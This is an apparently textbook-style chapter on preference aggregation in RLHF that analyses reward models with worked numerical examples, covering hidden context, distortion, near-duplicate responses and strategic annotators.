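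### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

Hidden differences in severity can also come from the labeling instructions, as in the mix of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels described earlier. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether training on that mix makes a reward model easier to exploit with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse. They trained separate reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, and both together. For pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, they counted how often each model scored the harmful reply higher. They also measured how often each model's scores matched human annotators' judgments of which reply to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

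| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers harmful reply | Helpfulness accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model rarely preferred the harmful reply, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Combining the labels recovered most of the helpfulness accuracy but raised the rate of harmful preferences to one in four. The Borda result suggests that this increase occurs because a harmful reply that does what the user asked tends to win on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness, so it can nearly tie with a refusal when the two are compared directly. The reply that does better against other responses then gets the higher reward.

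The experiment scored pairs of existing replies and didn't train a chatbot on these rewards. A chatbot trained on the combined reward wouldn't necessarily give harmful replies to a quarter of such prompts, because that rate would also depend on the reference policy and the KL penalty.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single number. The range is meant to represent disagreement caused by hidden context, so it doesn't shrink to a point as the dataset grows.

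They tried two versions. The mean-and-variance version gives each response a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. For a recorded winner and loser, its loss is

−log Φ( (m_w − m_l) / √(s_w² + s_l²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The quantity inside the logarithm is the probability that a random score for the winner exceeds a random score for the loser. The categorical version instead assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores, so it can represent lopsided distributions.

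DPL can measure how much hidden context affects a dataset. Its r² is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between the responses' average scores. A lower r² means more disagreement about the same response.

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

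Both versions detected the conflict, since r² was lowest on the combined data. But the mean-and-variance version's r² on the combined data was 0.53, the same as the categorical version's on the harmlessness data alone. A developer would therefore need a comparison dataset to know whether a particular value is a warning sign.

DPL also allows a developer to be risk-averse, by ranking responses on a low quantile of their scores. Suppose one reply has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The first has the higher mean, but its 1% quantile is −1.33, compared with 0.03 for the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1% quantile on the models trained on both sets of labels:

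| Reward model | Prefers harmful reply | Helpfulness accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without risk aversion, both versions of DPL preferred the harmful reply more often than the standard model did. With risk aversion, the categorical version nearly halved the standard model's rate but lost two points of helpfulness accuracy. Its rate was still well above the 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness.

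These results don't show that DPL measures severity. It learns from the same comparisons as the standard model, and in the H and S case those comparisons determine only that the gap between the means is 1.28 times the combined standard deviation. The loss is the same whether all the variance is assigned to H, which makes S the risk-averse choice, or to S, which makes H the risk-averse choice. Comparisons with other responses can show how to divide the variance, because a contested response tends to lose some comparisons even to poor responses. But these comparisons measure how often people dislike a response, not how badly it affects them.

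The normal distribution is also symmetric, so the mean-and-variance version penalizes a response equally whether a few people love it or a few people find it harmful. Risk aversion probably worked on the jailbreak prompts because disagreements about the replies were mostly about harm.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out that DPL also doesn't track each person's scores across outcomes. Suppose half the population likes outcomes A and B but not C, and the other half likes only C. DPL gives all three outcomes the same distribution, so it can't distinguish the sequence A then B, where one half likes both outcomes and the other likes neither, from B then C, where each half likes one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say this matters for tasks with several steps, such as controlling a robot, but not for fine-tuning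 a language model on single responses. They propose learning a set of reward functions that should include a good fit for each group.

### Distortion: how much welfare can be lost

The H and S case assumes that people always choose the response they prefer, however small the difference. If people choose more randomly between responses they value about equally, the comparisons carry some information about strength of preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this helps.

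Distortion measures the damage as the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method obtains, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average utility, and a method with a distortion of 3 can end up with a third of it. Borda's distortion is infinite when people always choose what they prefer.

Gölz and colleagues instead give each person their own Bradley–Terry model. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses x over y with probability σ(η[u(x) − u(y)]). The parameter η sets how strongly choices depend on differences in utility. At η = 0, people choose at random, and as η grows, they become almost certain to choose the response with higher utility for them.

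The main bound takes three steps, with U(x) for the average utility of x:

1. For one person, the probability of choosing x over y exceeds ½ by at most η[¼ · u(x) − ℓ · u(y)]. Here ¼ is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, and ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η is its average slope between 0 and η.
2. Averaging over people gives p(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ η[¼ · U(x) − ℓ · U(y)].
3. If x wins at least half its comparisons with the best response y, the left side isn't negative, so U(y)/U(x) is at most D = 1/(4ℓ) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)).

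For large η, D is about η/2. The Nash equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every alternative, so its distortion is at most D. A Borda winner doesn't have to beat the best response directly, so Gölz and colleagues compare both the Borda winner and the best response with the opponent distribution. They therefore apply the inequality twice and get an upper bound of D², or about η²/4. They also prove that Borda's distortion is at least about η when η is large.

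No rule that uses only one comparison per annotator can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many responses. In the proof, a small minority gets utility 1 from one special response and nothing from the rest, while the majority gets a tiny utility from every response except the special one. Gölz and colleagues balance the groups so that every preference probability is one half. The data then look like coin flips, so a rule can find the special response only by luck. If each annotator makes several comparisons, a more elaborate rule might find it, but Borda and the Nash equilibrium still can't guarantee a distortion below D.

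| η | Chance of choosing the worst response over the best | Lower bound for every rule (D) | Upper bound for Borda (D²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

H and S fit this model after rescaling. Suppose the tenth person gets a utility of 1 from S and 0 from H, and the other nine each get 0.01 from H and 0 from S. S then has 11 times the average utility of H. At η = 4.6, the nine choose H only 51% of the time because the difference in utility is so small for them, while the tenth almost always chooses S. H wins 46% of all comparisons, so the win rate correctly favors S. H wins a majority only when η exceeds 22.3, where D is 11.2, just above the actual ratio of average utilities.

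Gölz and colleagues suggest η = 4.6 as an illustration, assuming that people choose the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time. They call the resulting 2.34 for the Nash equilibrium a quite reasonable guarantee. However, a 1% error rate could come from inattention, which would be just as common when the difference is small, so it wouldn't measure strength of preference. People can also be very consistent about small things, such as whether an answer is short or has a table. If the nine people choose H 90% of the time, η has to be about 220. H then wins 81% of comparisons, and D is about 110. η grows, and the bound weakens, as the worst harm becomes more severe relative to the differences people reliably notice.

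A limit on KL divergence can make RLHF's results much worse. Suppose η = 10 and there are three responses, x, y and z. Nearly everyone gets utility 1 from z, 0.1 from x and 0 from y, but one person in 5,000 gets 1 from y and 0 from the others. Both x and y almost always lose to z, but that one person's preference makes y win slightly more often than x (0.025% versus 0.022%). If nearly all comparisons are against z, the reward model therefore scores y above x. Suppose also that the reference policy almost never gives z and splits its answers between x and y, and that the KL limit leaves room to choose freely between those two. RLHF then chooses y, although the average utility of x is 500 times that of y.

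Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion of this kind can grow exponentially with η, whereas the Nash equilibrium stays within D. Their construction needs an opponent distribution very different from the reference policy, and they leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two are the same. They also prove that RLHF's distortion is unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. They note that Chatbot Arena, which fits a similar model, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

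### Different responses for different people

So far everyone has received the same policy. If a system could recognize the tenth person, it could give them S and everyone else H, and average utility would be 0.09 higher than if everyone got S.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) develop a method for systems that know something about their users, such as their settings or custom instructions. The method uses one comparison per user to learn a single policy that responds to membership in groups, which can overlap. As the data grow, the policy's distortion within every group is at most D, relative to the best single policy for that group.

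The guarantee improves when a group's members want similar things. Brodkey and colleagues measure disagreement as the gap in average utility between giving each member their own favorite and using the group's best policy. With unlimited data, the learned policy loses at most D − 1 times that gap. For example, at η = 4.6, if the group's best policy gives an average utility of 0.80 and the members' own favorites would give 0.85, the loss is at most 0.067 and the distortion at most 1.09. If everyone in the group shares a favorite that the KL limit allows, the distortion approaches 1.

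One test of the method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, treating the ratings as utilities and generating one comparison per person from them. Choices followed the ratings exactly, so η was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. The method's average distortion for the worst-off of six groups was still only 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a single Nash policy and 1.12 for picking coffees at random. Random choice did better than the Nash policy because the Nash policy raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups. In a second test, a language model rated six answers to a science question while playing different personas. The corresponding figures were 1.07 for the method, 1.36 for the Nash policy and 1.74 for random choice.

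The coffee tests measure lost welfare unusually directly, and the losses are modest. But a disliked coffee does no serious harm, so the tests provide little evidence about rare, severe harm. Personalization also depends on recognizing who is at risk, and it doesn't protect third parties, whose welfare may not affect the comparisons at all.

### Harms that everyone recognizes

Many severe harms don't divide annotators as H and S do. Lin and Brown study crowds whose members have different goals but all want to avoid unsafe behavior. In their model, a person's utility for a sequence of actions is the sum of personal rewards for each step, minus a penalty K for each unsafe step. If K is more than twice the number of steps times the largest personal reward, everyone prefers every safe sequence to every unsafe one, because no personal gain can make up for even one unsafe step. Bradley–Terry reward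 learning follows the Borda ranking, so the learned reward also scores every safe sequence above every unsafe one.

This guarantee answers the worry that aggregating preferences will let other concerns outweigh safety, and it holds however much people disagree about everything else. However, it requires unanimity and covers only the order of the rewards. Once K is large enough to make everyone agree, making it ten times larger changes nobody's choices.

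The missing magnitude matters when a developer adds the learned reward to a separate reward for a new task, because the developer then has to guess how much weight to give safety. Lin and Brown tested this in six simulated control environments. They compared average task scores with those of a baseline that knew the true safety reward, and average safety violations with those from training on the task alone.

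| Method | Task score | Safety violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | 146% | 100% |
| Task reward plus learned crowd reward, equal weights | 82% | 5% |
| Lin and Brown's two methods | 92–93% | 2–3% |

Lin and Brown's methods learn a range of behaviors that different users prefer, rather than adding the rewards. All of these behaviors are safe if the users agree on safety. The methods then train a second policy to choose among them for the new task. When one type of user supplied ten times as much data as the others, the results barely changed, while adding the rewards worked noticeably worse. But safety deteriorated when Lin and Brown randomly flipped some of the labels.

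A small language-based test used one question and three kinds of reply, each with safe and harmful versions. Training on the task alone gave a task reward of 0.95 and a safety cost of 0.24. The proposed method brought the safety cost to zero but lowered the task reward to 0.75. All the users in these experiments were simulated and shared the safety preference by design, so the results don't show how often real annotators agree about safety.

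### Separate safety labels and constraints

A developer can also ask people about safety separately. The nine people who prefer H for themselves might still agree that S is safer, so S could be the unanimous choice on safety even though 90% prefer H. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) learns a reward and a safety constraint from different kinds of labels.

Lin and Brown included a baseline of this type, which learned a safety reward from safety-only labels and added it to the task reward. It averaged a task score of 104% with 1% of the violations, better than their own methods, which used mixed labels. The baseline given the true safety reward used it as a constraint that allowed no violations, and also had about 1%. Siththaranjan and colleagues' harmlessness-only model is further evidence that separate labels preserve the safety signal, since it preferred harmful replies far less often than the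 combined model.

Separate safety comparisons still record only which response is safer, not by how much. Suppose everyone says that S is safer than H, and a developer takes a weighted sum of the win rates for general preference and safety. With a uniform opponent, H leads by 0.4 on general preference and S leads by 0.5 on safety, so S scores higher overall if safety gets more than 44% of the weight. The same threshold would apply if H were only trivially less safe. The developer therefore has to choose a weight that reflects the severity of the harm. A constraint avoids trading safety against popularity and can rule out H even if 99% of people prefer it, but someone still has to set the limit.

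### Graded ratings

The most direct remedy is to ask people how good or bad each response is. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if a model is trained to predict people's utilities by minimizing squared error, and can give each response its own score, its predictions converge to the average utilities. This is because the mean of a set of values is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. In the H and S case, H's fitted score would be 0.91 below S's, even without data on who belongs to which group.

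This theorem is about utilities, and a rating is only a person's report of their utility. People may use the same scale differently, and the scale may be too short to record a strong preference. On a five-point scale, nine people might rate H one point above S, while the tenth rates it four points below, the largest gap the scale allows. H's average rating would then be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points higher, and training would favor H. If the scale let the tenth person report a 100-point gap and the others still reported one point, S's average would be 9.1 points higher.

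## Duplicate and near-duplicate responses

A language model can give one answer in many wordings, and preference datasets usually treat each wording as a separate response. Voting theorists have studied the same problem with candidates since 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman defined clones as candidates that every voter ranks together, with no other candidate in between. Two politicians from the same party could be clones even if voters disagree about which of them is better.

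Tideman proposed that a voting rule should be independent of clones. Removing one clone should not change whether the winner comes from the group of clones or, if not, which other candidate wins. According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), he tested several well-known rules and found that only the single transferable vote met this requirement. He then designed another rule, ranked pairs, that met it in nearly all cases. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) lists Borda's rule and plurality voting among the rules that fail it.

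Under plurality voting, near-identical candidates split their supporters' votes. The same can happen when annotators pick a favorite from a list of responses. Suppose 70% of annotators like three similar responses and the other 30% like a different one. Each of the three gets about 23% of the choices, so a standard reward model scores the less popular response highest. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) reports a reversal of this kind when each query had four responses instead of two. The learned reward favored GPT-3.5's responses over GPT-4's, although a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's.

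Adding a near-duplicate changes what every response is compared with, even though pairwise comparisons don't split votes. Suppose the only responses are A and B, and 60% of annotators prefer A. A developer then adds B′, a clumsier wording of B that every annotator ranks just below B. Against an opponent drawn uniformly from the three responses, B now has a higher win rate than A, 0.633 to 0.567, because B always beats B′ while A beats it only 60% of the time.

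### One more paraphrase of C

Clones can change the winner even when annotators don't care about wording. Take two paraphrases of A, two of B and one of C, and suppose that annotators treat paraphrases of the same answer as ties. If the opponent gives each of the five texts equally often, then

W(A) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.56

W(B) = 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54.

Adding a second paraphrase of C gives each answer a third of the texts, and B's win rate (0.600) now exceeds A's (0.567). The new text adds no information about what people prefer, but it raises C's share from 20% to 33%, past the one-quarter threshold. If the reference policy is also uniform over the texts, the optimal policy's probability of answering A at τ = 0.1 falls from 54% to 40%.

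### Splitting a fixed share among paraphrases

That calculation counts each distinct text once. If we instead sample opponents from a model, the paraphrases of an answer split the probability that the model gives that answer.

Suppose a model μ answers C 20% of the time, either always in the same sentence or in one of 1,000 sentences with a probability of 0.02% each. C contributes the sum of μ(c) · p(y ≻ c) over all its wordings c to the win rate of another response y. If annotators treat the wordings alike, p(y ≻ c) is the same for each, so the sum is 0.2 · p(y ≻ C) in both cases and every W stays the same. Only each answer's total probability under μ matters. The total probability of each answer under the optimal policy doesn't depend on the number of wordings either, because the closed form multiplies the reference probability of every wording of an answer by the same factor.

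This argument assumes that annotators are indifferent between the two wordings, B and B′. When the opponent gives A half the time and B and B′ a quarter of the time each, A's win rate is 0.55 regardless of which wording annotators prefer. If they all prefer B to B′, B's win rate rises from 0.45 to 0.575, which puts it ahead of A. B′ scores 0.325, so the average for the two wordings is still 0.45. If only 55% of annotators preferred B to B′, B would score 0.4625 and A would stay ahead.

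The distinction matters when developers remove exact duplicates. Suppose a model answers A 60 times in 100 samples, B 30 times and C 10 times. A and B each appear in six wordings, while C, a poor answer, appears in eight because poor answers vary more. Keeping one copy of each wording raises C's share from 10% to 40% and changes the target from A to B. Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so removing exact duplicates has almost no effect on them.

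### What the model happens to say

Even with a fixed share for each answer, μ reflects how often a model produces that answer, which can differ greatly from how many people want it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the two by surveying 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among responses selected to express different values, and giving the same everyday prompts to 21 language models.

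People's choices varied widely within every country, but the models' English responses mostly leaned toward secular and self-expression values. On average, four responses sampled from one model included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, and one that emphasized economic or physical security 30% of the time. (A GPT-4o judge classified the responses, with 80–91% accuracy on labeled examples.) More random sampling didn't reliably help. Annotators can't choose responses they aren't shown, and if the model is the reference policy, the win rate includes no comparisons against responses it never gives.

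Pooling responses from several models may not reduce duplication much, because different models often give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that two versions of Qwen gave the same motto word for word when asked to write one for a self-help page.

Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to write four responses together and have them represent diverse values. This raised the two coverage figures to 60% and 53%. Four alignment methods, including DPO, learned people's differing values better from these sets than from independent samples from 21 models.

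Writing responses together gives annotators a wider choice but changes the win-rate objective. If every set contained one A, one B and one C, all three pairs would be equally common and B would win, no matter how rarely the model gives C when it writes responses one at a time. Writing responses together also breaks IPO's assumption that they are drawn independently.

### Robustness to approximate clones

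Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to handle. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts Tideman's requirement to cover near-copies. It represents each response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together, and assumes that each annotator's reward changes only slightly over short distances.

A reward-learning method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of responses and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two results:

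- The new response and its neighbor get rewards within δ of each other.
- No existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

This is stricter than Tideman's requirement, because every reward has to stay nearly the same, not just the winner. It applies only when the observed preference shares match the true ones. With less data, comparisons involving a near-copy could add information.

Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting fails the test, even with a penalty on large rewards. The proof by Procaccia and colleagues uses three responses, where a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64%, and c beats a 55%. With equal weights, the average win rate is 0.53 for a and 0.50 for b. Adding an exact copy of c changes these to 0.51 for a and 0.53 for b. The fitted rewards follow the order of the average win rates, so a and b change places, and at least one of their rewards must change by an amount that doesn't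 shrink as ε does. These preferences form a majority cycle, but the paraphrases of C show that the same failure can happen without one.

### The weighted loss

The remedy that Procaccia and colleagues propose gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. It works as follows:

1. Choose a space S that represents all possible responses.
2. Set the weight w(y) to the fraction of S that is closer to y than to any other response in the dataset.
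3. Multiply the logistic loss for each pair by w(y) · w(y').
4. Multiply the penalty on each squared reward by w(y).

They illustrate the weights with a unit square. Responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy of the last response is added at (0.9, 1), the near-copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, a little more than the original had alone, so the other two responses lose only a little. A closer copy would change the combined weight less.

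The proof of robustness uses the same idea. A near-copy mostly shares the weight of the response it resembles, and annotators judge the two almost identically against other responses, so the loss barely changes. The proof bounds the change in rewards by a multiple of √ε, and the bound is looser when some response has a very small weight or the penalty on rewards is weak. This guarantees stability for copies that are close enough, but doesn't establish how close real responses must be.

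The weighted loss ranks responses by Σ w(y') p(y ≻ y'), which is the win rate with w in place of μ. The weights w come from the geometry of the responses instead of the model's sampling frequencies. The same weights would work in IPO's squared loss.

### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote texts about food, art or romance and also simulated the annotators. Romance was the favorite topic of 40% of these annotators, and food and art were each the favorite of 30%. A second dataset added restaurants as a fourth topic, which raised the share of texts about food or restaurants from a third to a half. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

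Ordinary reward learning gave the highest average reward to romance when the dataset excluded the restaurant texts, and to art when it included them. The weighted loss gave each topic roughly the same average reward on both datasets.

The experiment shows the weights can work when each text appears in only one comparison, a case the theory doesn't cover. However, the simulated population has the same structure as the one in the proof, so a reversal was likely. Procaccia and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show how common clones are, and that answers to a plain request to describe Paris might be more balanced.

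### Choosing what counts as similar

Halpern and colleagues point out that the weighted loss still depends on the embedding (the numerical representation of each text), the distance measure and the space S. To see how much S can matter, suppose a developer represents each response by a single number from 0 to 1, such as how formal it is, and A, C and B fall at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

| Space S | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Weighted win rate, A | Weighted win rate, B |
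| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.570 | 0.550 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.575 | 0.675 |

A wins if S covers the whole scale, and B wins if S covers only the range of the actual responses. Neither choice is obviously wrong or reflects anything about the annotators. In the Paris experiment, romance kept the highest reward under two choices of S. One was a cube in a 1,500-dimensional space, and Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that this cube may include many points that don't correspond to reasonable answers.

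Unusual responses also get larger weights. A nonsensical reply that resembles nothing else in the dataset can represent a large region of S and so get a large weight as an opponent.

The embedding can also place responses with opposite meanings close together, such as a medical instruction and its negation. Annotators will then have very different preferences about two "similar" responses, and the robustness theorem no longer applies. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found a milder version of this problem when it re-examined the evidence that models give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* had set its threshold for convergence at a similarity of 0.8, but 20–32% of pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded it while expressing different ideas. A developer who merged every pair above 0.8 would lose real alternatives.

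*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) treats weighting as a general problem that also arises when combining benchmark tasks or survey questions. The proposed weights satisfy symmetry, continuity and clone-resistance conditions, but they too depend on a given measure of distance.

### Clones in people's rankings

The best available evidence on real annotators comes from an experiment in which small groups ranked statements written by a language model. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) analyzed 2,581 cases in which five people ranked the same four statements. In 36.5% of cases, at least two statements were perfect clones, meaning that all five people ranked them next to each other, compared with 17.3% for randomly generated rankings.

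Delemazure then removed one statement from each pair of clones and checked whether this changed the result in a way that violates Tideman's requirement. The near-clones in the table are pairs that four of the five people ranked next to each other.

| Rule | Requirement met, perfect clones | Requirement met, near-clones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda | 91% | 71% |
| Ranked pairs | 100% | 83% |

Clones therefore changed the Borda result in a minority of cases, but often enough to matter. The statements all summarized the same group's opinions, so they were probably more alike than typical chatbot responses. Two statements can also be clones in this sense without being paraphrases. If all five people give the same ranking, any two statements next to each other in it are clones, however different they are.

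Ranked pairs did worse on near-clones because no reasonable rule can fully satisfy the near-clone requirement. Delemazure proves this with an example like the following. Of 201 people, 100 rank a over b over c, 100 rank c over b over a, and one ranks a over c over b. All but one person rank a and b next to each other, and everyone ranks b and c next to each other. If a wins, b should win after a drops out, but c beats b by 101 to 100. Choosing b or c leads to a similar contradiction.

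The example also shows that maximal lotteries resist exact clones but not approximate ones, as Halpern and colleagues note. With only b and c available, the maximal lottery always gives c. Adding a, a near-clone of b, makes it always give a, and would do so even with millions of people and a majority of one. Such narrow majorities barely affect IPO, which gives each of the three responses about a third of the time when μ and π_ref are uniform and τ = 0.1.

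## Strategic annotators

The calculations so far assume that annotators report their preferences honestly. An annotator who cares which response the model learns to give might do better by lying. In particular, Borda's rule rewards burying, which means ranking a strong rival below a candidate one likes less. An annotator whose true order is A, B, C, and who expects B to win, can bury B by submitting A, C, B.

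Under Borda count with ten candidates, a voter who honestly ranks a favorite first and its main rival second gives the favorite a one-point lead over the rival. Burying the rival in last place raises that lead to nine points, as much as nine honest voters would give. Under plurality voting, burying would have no effect because only first places count. Maskin defends Borda by treating the candidates a voter ranks between two others as a sign of a large gap in utility, but burying makes that gap look larger than it is.

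### The remark about honest men

Borda supposedly answered this objection by saying, "My scheme is intended only for honest men." A history of French voting theory from the Mathematical Association of America calls the remark "famously reported" and cites a 1919 work by Mascart, published more than a century after Borda's death. Borda may well have said it, but this evidence is late and second-hand.

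According to MAA, the French Academy of Sciences adopted the method for membership elections in 1795, on the recommendation of the statesman Pierre Daunou. Napoleon, who was elected under it, asked for a review in 1800. In his report, Daunou turned against the method, objecting that the result between two candidates varied with the ranks voters gave to the others, which is what burying exploits. The Academy's successor nevertheless kept the method for some elections. Modern theorists have also returned to the remark. *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men* (Lehtinen, 2007) used simulations to study strategic voting and welfare under the rule.

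### Eleven annotators in a hundred

In the three-response example, 100 honest annotators give A 120 points, B 130 and C 50. Each supporter of A who reports preferring C to B moves one point from B to C. A and B tie if ten supporters do this, and A wins 120 to 119 if eleven do.

The same threshold applies to win rates. If a share x of all annotators, all of them supporters of A, report C over B, then p(B ≻ C) falls to 0.9 − x. Against a uniform opponent,

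W(A) = 1.7/3, W(B) = (1.8 − x)/3, W(C) = (1 + x)/3.

A leads once x exceeds 0.1, which means p(B ≻ C) has fallen below 0.8.

Annotators don't have to submit rankings to do this. Someone who sees one pair at a time can label A against B and A against C honestly, and flip only the labels that should favor B over C. If the three pairs are equally common, flipping about one label in thirty across the dataset is enough. Bradley–Terry rewards rank the responses in the same order as the win rate here, so the same false labels also work on ordinary reward learning. Siththaranjan and colleagues warned of this problem in RLHF, based on their Borda theorem and the literature on voting.

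Acting strategically is harder for an annotator than for a voter in one respect, though, because a voter sees the full list of candidates. An annotator comparing B with C has to guess that A is also in the dataset and that B is A's main rival.

Burying can also backfire. If all 60 supporters of A bury B, the scores are A 120, C 110 and B 70. Annotators who rank B first and A last might then report C over B. If eleven of them do, C wins by 121 to 120, although 90% of annotators actually prefer B to C and A's supporters like C least. If between 21 and 39 of A's supporters bury B, A wins whatever the other 40 annotators report, but A's supporters would have to coordinate to stay within that range.

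### When the policy is random

A policy trained with a KL penalty spreads probability over several answers, so burying can help or do harm before the number of annotators doing it reaches any threshold. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, if 20 in 100 annotators bury B, A's share of the IPO policy's answers rises from 40% to 52% and C's from 4% to 10%, while B's falls from 56% to 38%. A's supporters get both their favorite and their last choice more often.

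Whether that is a worthwhile tradeoff depends on how much they like B. Suppose a supporter of A values C at 0, A at 1 and B in between. If they start from honest labels, burying B a little raises their expected utility only if they value B below 0.78. At τ = 1 the cutoff is 0.09, and at τ = 0.01 it is almost 1. Weakening the KL penalty therefore gives more annotators a reason to lie.

### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies

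Replacing Borda with another voting rule wouldn't remove the problem entirely. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this in the 1970s for rules that pick one winner from voters' rankings, accept every possible ranking, and allow at least three candidates to win. Under any such rule, either one fixed voter always gets their favorite, or in some situation a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

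The theorem doesn't show how often such situations arise. In the three-response example, a rule that selects the Condorcet winner gives nobody a reason to lie. The supporters of A already get A, and everyone else already reports A as worse than both alternatives. With some other set of preferences, someone would gain by lying under that rule, but the theorem gives no reason to think that all rules are equally easy to manipulate.

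It also doesn't apply directly to a policy that gives different responses at random. A random rule is strategyproof if honesty is always a voter's best choice. Gibbard later proved that every such rule is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single voter's ballot or chooses between two fixed candidates. This rules out most methods but leaves some that treat everyone equally. One is to draw an annotator at random and use their favorite response, so the probability of each response is the share of annotators who rank it first.

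Another is fine-tuning on preferred responses, described earlier, with pairs drawn from a fixed μ. Each label then determines only which of two responses the model will imitate. If a supporter of A who prefers B to C flips the label between them, probability moves from B to C and A gains nothing, so lying can only hurt the supporter. This assumes perfect imitation, a single round of training, and no effect on other prompts. The method also has a lower win rate, 0.528 in the example compared with 0.576 for IPO at τ = 0.1.

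IPO lacks this protection because it exponentiates the win rates and then normalizes them, so lowering B's score raises A's probability. With a very strong penalty, the IPO policy becomes almost linear in the win rates and the incentive nearly disappears, which is consistent with the cutoff of 0.09 at τ = 1.

The theorem also assumes that each voter submits a complete ranking, but an annotator may label only a few pairs. With 1,000 labels on each pair and τ = 0.1, flipping one label from B to C raises A's probability by about 0.07 percentage points. An annotator acting alone therefore has only a weak incentive to flip a label.

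### The price of strategyproof learning

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied what must be given up to remove the incentive to label strategically altogether. In their model, each of k annotators labels n fixed pairs. An annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic annotator labels as if they had different weights, aiming for a policy that scores well on their true weights.

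The simplest example has two annotators and two features. Response a has half a unit of each feature, while response b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. The first annotator values only the first feature, and the second annotator values only the second. With honest labels, a has the higher total reward, 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature, a's reported total falls to 0.5 while b's stays at 0.75, so b wins. The first annotator's actual reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second annotator's falls from 0.5 to zero.

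They also construct a case where one liar reduces the average reward from nearly the maximum to nearly zero under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a 2024 method that fits a separate reward for each annotator and maximizes the sum of these rewards. The other annotators have weak preferences, and the liar reports one about as strong as all of theirs combined. The win-rate objective limits the effect of such exaggeration because it counts choices, so an annotator who supplies 1% of the labels on every pair can't change any response's win rate by more than 0.01.

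Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's results to prove that, with k annotators, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case, even with unlimited data. Suppose 100 annotators each have a different favorite but share a second choice that they like almost as much. Choosing the second choice nearly satisfies everyone. Choosing a random annotator's favorite is strategyproof but satisfies only that annotator.

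That is a worst case, and the loss can be much smaller. With the utilities assigned earlier to the three responses, choosing a random annotator's favorite gives an average utility of 4.04. Always answering A gives 6.0, and always answering B, the Borda winner when annotators report honestly, gives only 1.3.

To get around the limit, they propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each annotator's feature weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses a policy cautiously to allow for estimation error. If three annotators' weights for a feature are −1, 0.2 and 0.5, the median is 0.2. If the third annotator claims a weight of 50 instead, the median stays at 0.2, but the average jumps from −0.1 to 16.4.

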